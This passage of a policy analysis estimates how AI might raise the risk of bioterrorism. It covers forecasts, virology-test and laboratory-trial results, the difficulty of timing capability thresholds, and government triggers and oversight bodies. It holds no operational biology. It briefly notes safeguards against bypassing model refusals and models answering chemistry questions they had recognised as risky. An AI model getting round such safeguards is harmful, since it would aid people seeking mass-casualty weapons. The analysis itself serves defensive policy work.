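The reason is that he uses two kinds of average. He gives each quantity a range. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The 2,000 is the median, so half the results are higher and half are lower. The 2.5 million is the mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards.

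For example, suppose an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people. The median is 1 million, but the mean is 3.7 million. Righetti uses a lognormal distribution with the same range and a long upper tail. Its median is about 1 million, and 0.15% of that is 1,500, which is much closer to 2,000. Rounding and the exact shapes of the distributions probably explain the remaining difference.

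The choice between mean and median affects the estimated value of prevention. Expected harm is normally a mean, because planners must budget for rare disasters as well as typical results. If Righetti's results are also roughly lognormal, their mean is about four times their median. Expected deaths would then be about 8,000 a year before AI crosses the two thresholds and nearly 60,000 afterwards. With his assumptions unchanged, the increase would be worth more than $400 billion a year rather than $100 billion.

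### What other forecasters think

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) in the scenario where AI crosses the first two thresholds. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). The summary on GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also gives 0.1% and 0.6%, but with about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage, so people may quote different figures for the same work.

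The reviewers' agreement with Righetti only modestly supports his estimates, because they had read his reasoning and seen his numbers first. Their individual estimates differed a lot, and some of their ranges did not overlap. Three considered raising intent in the AI scenario but decided that it was too speculative. This may partly explain why their median is close to the 0.7% that Righetti's values give without the doubling.

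A larger study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change in 13 scenarios with different AI capabilities. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

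The experts also expected safeguards to work well. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of the leading models private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their refusals, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards would remove almost 90% of the added risk. However, the question assumed that the measures were in force, and Anthropic's 11-month lapse shows that they may not be.

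OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by the time the study came out, years before most participants expected. Taken literally, the experts' estimate of the risk should therefore have risen to 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that it would not have. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the probability of a similar event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the results of Active Site's trial. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The two panels were made up differently, so the comparison is loose. But participants in the first study may have assumed that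 a model able to pass the test would also be a good laboratory assistant, which the trial later gave reason to doubt.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success only about doubled the forecast chance of an outbreak. Righetti's model is more sensitive to novices' success, partly because it considers only lone attackers. The forecasters' estimates also included laboratory accidents and attacks by states, and helping novices would do little to change the risk of either.

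The two approaches are not fully independent, since Righetti used the institute's survey as one of his sources. They also differ in scope. His estimate covers epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths caused by one kind of attacker, while the institute's covers epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths from any human cause.

### Objections to putting a number on it

There is almost no base rate for any of these estimates, because no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic on this scale. Waiting for more data would not help much. The probability of going 30 years without such an attack would be 96% if the yearly chance were 0.15%, and 73% if it were 1.05%. Thirty years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

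Critics can also say that the figures for intent are guesses. Righetti agrees that intent is one of the hardest quantities to estimate, and his ranges for biology PhDs and STEM graduates each span a factor of 100. One of his comparisons assumes that people try to cause an epidemic about as often as Americans try to assassinate their president, or roughly 0.1 attempts per million people a year. Public records may miss many plots. They show about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Interest in a weapon can also spread through imitation, so past rates may not predict future ones.

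His result is very sensitive to this guess. An appendix to the report estimates that about one person in a billion would seriously pursue such an attack in a given year, whereas the main model uses one in 33 million for STEM graduates. If the lower rate applied to everyone without a PhD, and still doubled when AI crossed the thresholds, the yearly chance would rise from about 0.1% to 0.3%, and AI would roughly double the risk instead of multiplying it by seven.

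Critics also complain of false precision, since a figure like 1.05% looks exact even when the range around it is enormous. Experts have long disagreed about whether numerical risk assessment suits terrorism at all. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, reached very different conclusions with similar models, and that many researchers prefer a "semi-quantitative" approach that combines numbers with qualitative judgement.

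Multiplying the probabilities of several stages can also bias the estimate downwards. Someone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually able and determined, so their chance of passing the next stage should be higher than an ordinary person's. People tend to forget this and set the probability of every stage too low. Righetti warned his reviewers about the problem, but one still said the process seemed to compound errors and that they lost track of what they thought.

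Chan and colleagues avoid such calculations by sorting biological AI capabilities into tiers, based on what each capability could do, who can use it and how bad the consequences might be. They call the tiers a heuristic, not a validated score. This approach is more modest, but an official can't compare a tier with the cost of a safeguard.

Finally, the model excludes state programmes, groups as large as Aum's, and attacks with agents that do not spread between people. Righetti therefore suggests that his result may be a lower bound for the total biological risk from AI at this level. That is true only if he has not overestimated the risk from lone attackers, and his figures for intent may be too high. In the two-threshold scenario he also leaves the expected death toll of an epidemic unchanged, although AI might speed up vaccine development.

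### The case for explicit assumptions

Officials have to make these assumptions whether or not they write them down. Someone who calls the risk small without giving a number has still assumed something about how many people want to cause an epidemic, but nobody else can check that assumption. Righetti's critics can reject one assumption, keep the rest and see how the result changes, as the examples about intent show. An online version of the model lets anyone do this.

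Laboratory trials could narrow the model's range for laboratory success, but they would reveal nothing about intent, on which government agencies may have private information. The model's estimate of expected deaths depends on both. When Righetti raises STEM graduates' chance of laboratory success alone, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises the share of them with intent alone, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. When he raises both, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A government that monitored only AI capabilities could therefore miss a rise in intent that would greatly increase the risk.

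Rough estimates can be good enough for some decisions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has crossed the first two thresholds, that safeguards would prevent 90% of the added harm, and that this harm amounts to $100 billion a year. Under the earlier rule for precautionary safeguards, they would be worth up to $9 billion a year. If Righetti's estimate were ten times too high, they would still be worth up to $900 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year is worthwhile in either case, but whether to adopt one that costs $5 billion a year depends on how accurate the model is.

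### Moving the risk on a national register

Righetti plots his estimates on the British risk grid and finds that AI beyond the first two thresholds would move the risk from lone attackers up one likelihood band. The register assesses attacks over two years, so his estimate of 0.15% a year becomes 0.3%, in the 0.2% to 1% band. His estimate with such AI, 1.05% a year, becomes 2.1%, in the 1% to 5% band. The reviewers' medians would raise the risk from 0.2%, on the boundary between the two lowest bands, to about 1.2%, also in the 1% to 5% band.

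Crossing the third threshold would nearly quadruple expected deaths, from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, but would not change the risk's position on the grid. The likelihood over two years would be 2.6%, still in the 1% to 5% band, and the impact would already be at the top level.

British officials could not copy these figures directly into their register, because Righetti counts attackers and deaths worldwide. Britain has just under 1% of the world's population, so its proportional share of an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be about 20,000 deaths, far above the minimum of 1,000 for a catastrophic impact. But an epidemic that killed 10,000 people worldwide might kill fewer than 100 in Britain, and would belong lower on the grid.

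The closest entry on the register is larger-scale CBRN attacks, at 1% or less over two years. If officials accepted Righetti's central estimate for AI beyond the first two thresholds, and most of these epidemics had a catastrophic impact in Britain, this scenario alone would move the entry into the next band. His full range is much less helpful, because 0.3% to 24% over two years spans three of the five bands. The risk could be no higher than his central estimate without the new AI capabilities, or high enough to make an epidemic started by a lone attacker at least as likely as the pandemic on the register.

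## Why it is hard to forecast when a threshold will be crossed

Righetti estimates how much the risk would rise if AI crossed his thresholds, but he gives no date. Governments want a date because a screening law or a vaccine factory can take years to set up. Forecasters have offered dates and probabilities for two decades, long enough to check several of them against events.

### What a forecast is about

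A prediction that AI will become dangerous in biology in a certain year could refer to a test score, measured uplift, a developer's declaration or an actual attack. The table shows how a prediction of 2025 would have turned out for each.

| Subject of the forecast | Event that would confirm it | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | Happened by April |
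| Measured uplift | AI significantly raises novices' success in a laboratory trial | Active Site's trial found no significant effect |
| Developer's declaration | A company treats a model as over its threshold | Anthropic and OpenAI did so as a precaution; Google DeepMind did not |
| Attack | Someone uses AI to cause mass deaths with a biological agent | No known case |

A test score depends almost entirely on the model, whereas the other three also depend on what users, companies or attackers do.

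In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a US Senate subcommittee one of the best-known warnings. He said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would fill the gaps in people's knowledge and enable many more of them to carry out large biological attacks. That put the date between July 2025 and July 2026, which closely matched when AI companies began to treat the threshold as possibly crossed. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI took a similar step in July. But Amodei runs one of those companies, and both acted because they could not rule out the risk. It remains unconfirmed that AI has made many more people capable of such attacks. The only large laboratory trial did not find the effect, but it used models from the start of the period he named. He did not predict an attack, so the absence of one doesn't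 count against his forecast.

### The virology test

In its survey, which TIME dates to between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the experts and superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median answer was after 2030.

The institute then compared AI with the human teams, working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic prevention and helped create the test. They found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the best team. The forecasters had expected this to take at least five years, but it happened within about four months.

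They had also based their forecasts on a mistaken idea of what AI models could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, scored higher than the median individual virologist. Beating a typical specialist is easier than matching the best team, but a model that could do it had been available for ten months when the survey began. Hardly anyone knew, because SecureBio did not publish its results until April 2025.

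### The laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result of Active Site's trial, the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

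The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. All three groups' medians were too high in both columns, and even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mostly because they expected almost a third of novices to succeed with the internet alone. They thought AI would add only ten percentage points, the smallest relative effect that any group predicted. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. The survey included only 17 virologists, so chance could also explain some of the difference between the groups.

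After learning the result, the forecasters predicted what a repeat of the trial would find. Their median forecast for the success rate of the group with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a narrow range given that one more success among the 77 people with AI in the original trial would have moved the result by 1.3 points. The forecasters had just seen the same figure and each other's predictions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If newer models have stopped giving the bad advice that misled people in 2025, 7% could easily be too low.

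### The Lugar survey

Experts were making similar forecasts long before chatbots. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. He sent 132 questionnaires and received 85 replies. People now often cite the survey as predicting a 50% chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years. Righetti, for instance, describes that figure as the experts' own estimate.

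None of the experts gave that figure, because the survey never asked for it. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, asked about each type of weapon separately and inferred that the combined risk was "as high as 50%". The median five-year estimates were 10% for a nuclear attack, 10% for a major biological attack, 15% for a chemical one and 25% for a radiological one. If the four risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be

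1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48%

Lugar warned that the risks were not independent. If the same few terrorist groups posed all of them, the combined chance could be as low as 25%, the figure for a radiological attack alone.

The individual answers were rough too. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which taken literally means that years six to ten add no risk. For a biological attack, the mean five-year estimate was 19.7%, almost twice the median, because a few people gave very high numbers.

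By the end of 2009, Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, observed that the world had avoided the worst cases and that the estimates would hold up only if 2010 was a terrible year, which it was not. The closest the world came to a worst case was a series of bombings in Iraq in which insurgents released chlorine, but the explosions killed far more people than the gas did.

This is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems, because a forecast of a 50% chance of an attack within five years also implies a 50% chance of no attack. If one forecaster had said 50% and another 5%, five years without an attack should make us favour the second by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.50). The record is even weaker evidence against the biological forecasts. The experts' median for a major biological attack was 20% over ten years, and at that rate there would be a 64% chance of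 no attack in two decades. The survey's biological estimates may have been far too high, but twenty years without such an attack is not enough to show that they were.

Sceptics have a stronger argument when they consider many such warnings together. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, and covers the roughly 25 years since Aum Shinrikyo. Luck can easily explain one quiet decade, but it is harder to explain a long series of failed warnings that way. However, the people who gave these warnings read and cited each other, so their errors are not all independent.

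Experts' motives may also skew their forecasts. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects reactions to Lugar's survey, including one from Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal*, who argued that arms experts naturally tend to overstate risk because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. None of Lugar's respondents thought their country was spending too much on preventing proliferation, which fits Bialik's argument but would also be true if they were right. His explanation does not fit the virology test, where biosecurity experts had just as much reason to exaggerate but greatly underestimated what AI could do.

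### A timetable for the thresholds

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a forecaster published a timetable for when AI would cross biological thresholds. The median date for AI to provide basic support to novices was late 2025. This level roughly matches Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High threshold. Advanced support for experts, which roughly matches the companies' higher thresholds, was forecast for late 2026, and advanced support for novices for early 2028.

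The forecast date for novices was close to when companies made their precautionary decisions, though they had already made some of them when the forecast appeared. No laboratory evidence yet shows that models reached that level in 2025. The forecast date for experts has not quite arrived. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed CB-2, though the wording of that threshold has changed since the forecast.

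The forecaster based the late-2026 date partly on progress in software. METR measures the length of programming task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecaster expected this length to reach eight hours by about April 2026 and thought that an AI able to do such tasks more reliably could also give experts advanced help in biology. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, so software progressed slightly faster than forecast. Anthropic still judged its models short of CB-2 seven months later, so progress in programming may be a poor guide to when a model can replace a leading biologist.

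### Do the errors run in one direction?

These cases suggest that people expect AI models to reach a given test score later than they do, and to have real-world effects sooner than they do. The pattern is clearest when comparing the virology test with the laboratory trial, because both surveys asked similar kinds of people about similar models. Progress on other biology tests has been surprising too. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes models overtaking experts on several biology tests within two years.

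Forecasts of AI progress may seem to be too late more often than they are, partly because late forecasts can be proved wrong sooner. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain score in 2032, we will know the forecast was too late as soon as a model reaches that score, but we cannot know it was too early until 2032. Nearly all the errors visible by 2026 in long-range forecasts of test scores will therefore be predictions that were too late. The Forecasting Research Institute identified one of the capabilities in its survey as already met and another as probably met. Its participants' forecasts for some of the others may still prove right, or even too early.

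The laboratory evidence also only partly fits the hypothesis. Forecasters overestimated novices both with and without AI, so part of their mistake was about biology rather than technology. In contrast, novices found growing cells easier than Active Site's researchers had expected.

For attacks, the hypothesis is little more than a guess. Lugar's combined figure was probably too high, but forecasts of a fraction of a percent a year could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without anyone noticing for decades. The 15 people who predicted Active Site's results most accurately put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting terrorism, so their lower estimate may be no more reliable than the group's.

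### Where the errors come from

Test scores rarely rise in a straight line, because they have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a model scores 5% and its odds of a correct answer double every six months. Its score would rise to about 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% over the next two and a half years. A forecaster who saw only the first rise, of about 4.5 points, and expected the same rise every six months would predict a score of 50% after five years, but the model would reach it in just over two. Near the top of the scale, the same method would predict scores that are too high, because scores flatten out there even if the model keeps improving.

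The highest achievable score on a test may also be below 100%. SecureBio found a few cases in which AI models' answers consistently differed from the experts' answer key, and began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. If some of the official answers are wrong, a better model could get a lower score. A forecast of when AI will reach 95% on such a test might therefore never come true, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the AI is.

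A second source of error is that nobody knows what existing models can do until somebody tests them properly. More than a year passed between the release of Gemini 1.5 Pro and SecureBio's results. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* cites this delay in arguing for more rigorous testing before release. The delay is also a reason to test models before forecasting their progress. If the experts had known in December 2024 that models already outperformed ordinary virologists, many of them would presumably have chosen an earlier date for models to match the best team.

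Forecasts of how much models would help in the laboratory have mostly been too high, because people who saw models pass expert tests expected them to be good laboratory coaches as well. Even when a model can help, people may not use it. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had contributed to its test whether an AI that performed as well as they did would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. When it asked whether they currently used language models in their work, all of them said no. This was an early, informal question to a small group, and many of them have probably started using the models since, but it shows that a capability can exist for some time without much practical effect.

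Companies can also reword a threshold after people have forecast when it will be crossed. Anthropic has rewritten its higher threshold at least twice since the 2025 timetable, so the forecast for late 2026 might be correct under one wording and wrong under another. Forecasters can only address this by recording the exact wording they used and its date.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that some companies are starting to set their thresholds for concern so high that real virologists would fall below them, even though those virologists have skills that could do serious harm. If the threshold rises each time models improve, the predicted crossing can stay a year away indefinitely. A company could reply that a real virologist can also do lab work, so a model needs a higher score on a written test to be equally dangerous. That is a fair reason to set the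 threshold higher, but not to raise it with every release.

Successful safeguards can make a good forecast look bad. If a warning leads companies to block dangerous requests and DNA suppliers to check their customers, and no attack follows, the warning may seem exaggerated. Lugar wanted his survey to encourage stronger controls on weapons, and he had co-founded a programme that secured Soviet stockpiles. Some of that work may have prevented the attacks his respondents feared, but nobody can tell how much, and a forecaster who credits prevention whenever an attack doesn't happen can never be proved wrong. Making separate forecasts with and without the safeguard, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, is better because people can then at least check whether the safeguard was in place.

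Finally, a threshold can have two crossing dates, one for the leading companies' models and a later one for models that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to eight months, so if a leading model crossed a threshold in October 2026, a downloadable one might follow between February and June 2027. Safeguards on the leading model would then matter less because, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, people can use and adapt open models in private, outside any regulatory regime. The estimate covers general progress, though, and the delay could be longer in biology if developers of open models leave dangerous material out of the training data.

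### Planning without a date

A planner can ask forecasters for a range instead of a single year. The date by which they think a crossing is 10% likely is often more useful than the median, because a government that prepares for the median will be too late half the time even if the forecast is perfect. Under EU rules, developers are already expected to estimate such timelines. When the range is wide, officials can look for decisions that make sense across most of it. Edieal Pinker recommended this approach in a 2005 analysis of terror warnings, which Baxter and colleagues quote. He noted that most of Lugar's experts put the ten-year chance of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%, and that the top of that range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom.

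Conditional forecasts are another option. Parry and colleagues asked people how likely a large outbreak in 2028 would be if a repeat trial found that half the novices with AI completed the core tasks. The median answer was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% completed them. Officials could decide now what they would do after such a result, without guessing when it will come. They should not treat the 1.3% as fixed, however, because experts had forecast that the risk would rise if AI matched the best virologists, and the later survey did not show that rise.

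The most practical method is to compare the forecast with the time a safeguard takes to build. Suppose a new system for checking DNA orders would take 18 months, and there is a 20% chance that AI will cross the relevant threshold within that time. If the chance stays the same in every month, the median date is more than four and a half years away, and a minister who saw only the median might put the project off.

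Even if work starts today, there is a 20% chance that the crossing comes before the system is ready. Delay makes this worse:

chance that the crossing comes first = 1 − 0.8^(months until the system is ready / 18)

| Work starts | System ready in | Chance that the crossing comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 18 months | 20% |
| In 6 months | 24 months | 26% |
| In a year | 30 months | 31% |
| In 18 months | 36 months | 36% |

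If the government will accept only a 5% chance of a crossing, it needs the system in about four months and should have started 14 months ago. The conclusion that it is already late does not depend much on the forecast's accuracy. If the true chance of a crossing within 18 months were 10%, half the original estimate, the government would still be about nine months late.

Building faster helps more than forecasting better. If the government could finish in nine months instead of 18, the chance that the threshold is crossed first would fall from 20% to about 11%, and any unprotected period would be shorter. A crossing during an 18-month project would leave the country unprotected for about nine months on average, so the expected unprotected time is 20% of nine months, or 1.8 months. For a nine-month project, it is about half a month.

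Starting early can also be wasteful, because the threshold may never be crossed and some safeguards go out of date or, like stockpiled medicines, expire. Officials can reduce the waste by beginning with slow but cheap work, such as drafting a law, agreeing technical standards and recruiting staff, and delaying expensive purchases until there is stronger evidence. They can also favour safeguards that would be useful anyway. DNA screening, unlike a classifier for one company's model, would help against people who never use AI.

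Starting early would be much better than waiting for a developer to announce that its model has crossed the threshold. If downloadable models reached the same capability four to eight months after the announcement, a system that was started at the announcement and took 18 months to build would be ready 10 to 14 months after anyone could obtain that capability without a company monitoring its use.

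## Who must act on a warning

A government that doesn't want to wait for a developer's announcement has to decide what else would make it act and who would have to act. It can settle both in advance with a trigger, which pairs an indicator with an action that someone must take when the indicator appears. For example, a rule could require the US Commerce Department to propose wider DNA screening within 90 days if AI doubles novices' success in a laboratory trial.

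### The bird flu cases in Cambodia

In 2023, Situation Room staff told Raj Panjabi, then the top White House biosecurity official, that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars within days to vaccines and treatments.

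Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls that he advised waiting. His team had agreed before the alert to escalate if there was sustained human-to-human transmission. They worked with health officials to compare records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years, and found no unexpected rise in cases. In his view, the trigger kept officials from both dismissing a real emergency and escalating a false alarm.

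This is Panjabi's own account of a false alarm, so it is better evidence about avoiding false alarms than about catching real ones. Sustained spread is also a late sign. If infections doubled every four days, spending 12 days confirming the spread would leave eight times as many people infected. That delay may be reasonable when the action costs billions. Two cases in one family were enough to justify a cheap action such as checking hospital records, which the team did without waiting.

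### Three triggers for AI and biology

Panjabi argues that nobody has applied this discipline to AI. Bill Gates warned that AI crossed thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attack. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line, but says no action followed because no one had decided in advance what to do. He proposes three signs to watch for, each with an action to take if it appears.

| Sign | Action Panjabi pairs with it | What officials would still have to settle |
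|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators try to elicit dangerous help from models before release | Which problems count, and how many people must succeed |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools | How to recognise such a sequence before those tools exist |
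| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work needs | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remotely operated "cloud" laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers | How large a reduction is substantial |

Panjabi deliberately leaves a chatbot answering a dangerous question off the list. The signs on it all concern the gap between knowing something and being able to do it in a laboratory, where Active Site's trial found that AI helped least. They are therefore less likely than a test score to trigger an expensive response to a model that only provides information.

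Their weakness is that two of the actions are ways of detecting the signs meant to trigger them. Independent testing before release would help to produce the evidence about novices, so it has to start before that evidence appears. Likewise, a watermark can identify an AI-generated sequence only if the design tool's developer has already added it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on which Panjabi draws, lists watermarking, pre-release testing and broader screening as still needing investment. Panjabi, a member of the commission, has made a good case for paying for them now, but that case does not depend on a trigger.

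The Cambodian plan specified a warning sign, an official and a funding decision. The AI proposals do not specify who must act or by when, and without a numerical threshold, officials could disagree about whether a sign had appeared. Read loosely, the sign about novices appeared in 2025, when some participants in Active Site's trial grew cells with AI's help. If the sign requires that they succeeded because of AI, the trial did not clearly show that.

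### Who is watching

Several institutions could notice one of these signs, but most of them have no power to make anyone respond.

| Watcher | What it can see | What a worrying finding obliges |
|---|---|---|
| US AI standards centre (CAISSI) | Models that it tests with developers' cooperation | No automatic action |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that it tests by agreement | No automatic action, though it can advise and publish |
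| EU AI Office | Developers' safety and incident reports, and models it evaluates | No automatic penalty, but the EU can require changes and impose fines |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret information about states and groups | A report to leaders, who decide |
| AI developers | Test results and users' requests | Whatever the law and their own policies require |

CAISSI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It got its current name after a September 2026 executive order required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

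The centre's work with the company Scale AI produced a useful finding about safeguards, but no score on the resulting test obliges anyone to act. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous, and their refusals did not correspond to the balance of risk and benefit. Scale's head of policy says that the government must interpret the results and make the decisions.

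CSIS wants the American centre to test biological design tools as well, including non-commercial ones. This would help fill a gap in monitoring, because their developers are often universities with no safety team or published threshold.

Britain is adding a second institution, an AI Biosecurity Lab that will work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will have £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as free use of models and computing. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts the wider national initiative at £165 million. The lab will be an independent non-profit that builds defences rather than policing developers, so its reliance on two of them is less troubling than it would be for a regulator. It may still find it awkward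 to publish results that embarrass its donors.

### Duties and promises

The EU has the strongest binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

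A code of practice from July 2025 offers developers one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused, but the Act still binds Meta. The code requires signatories to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For each severe risk, a developer must set measurable tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. The developer must justify this estimate, which may be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

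The code comes close to requiring triggers, because it links a sign to an action and also calls for a forecast. However, developers set their own tiers, so two companies could comply with very different ones. The AI Office can challenge a tier it thinks is too high, but it would have to argue over the same vague words, such as "significantly", that assessors of Anthropic's thresholds disagree about.

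In the United States, these duties come mainly from state law. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. At the federal level, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense noted in July 2026 that no mandatory framework required developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model.

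The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and did not change that. The companies promised internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Panjabi objects that the accord leaves them largely free to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Independent assessment of this kind is also very new. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists SecureBio's external review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio calls the review the first of its kind.

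Suppose a new laboratory trial found in December 2026 that a current model made novices three times as likely to succeed. The accord would not require the model's developer to do anything specific. California's law defines incidents mainly as harm that has already happened or a developer's loss of control over a model, so the result would probably not count as one. The developer would have to follow its own published plan, which might not cover the case, and no American official would clearly be required to act. In Europe, the result would be relevant to the developer's duty to assess and reduce the risk, and the AI Office could ask what the developer was doing about it.

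### What has changed since October 2026

The federal government has begun to set up a system for receiving warnings. Its new Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the force's vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The force has also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risk that will cover biosecurity.

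The task force's leaders have warned companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". But according to a White House account, new laws or rules were not discussed at their first meeting, so it is unclear what penalty a silent company would face. Clayton's job includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Those plans would be an obvious place to set triggers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may instead let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise, but it would let the companies burdened by a trigger decide where to set it.

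On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that the new task force will incorporate the work of an AI task force the department announced in January. The administration set up the earlier group to challenge state AI laws in court, so the duties in California and New York may not survive in their present form.

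The most concrete change, a new federal policy, came the same day. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check customers' identities and screen their orders. Agencies will phase it in over 340 days. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Other specialists welcomed the policy but noted that it does not cover people without federal funding, that it applies only in the United States, and that the agency in charge has no assured budget for the work.

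NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could use existing text to extend coverage beyond federal grantees. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, which would make the limit to American territory matter less. She also warns of congressional gridlock and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

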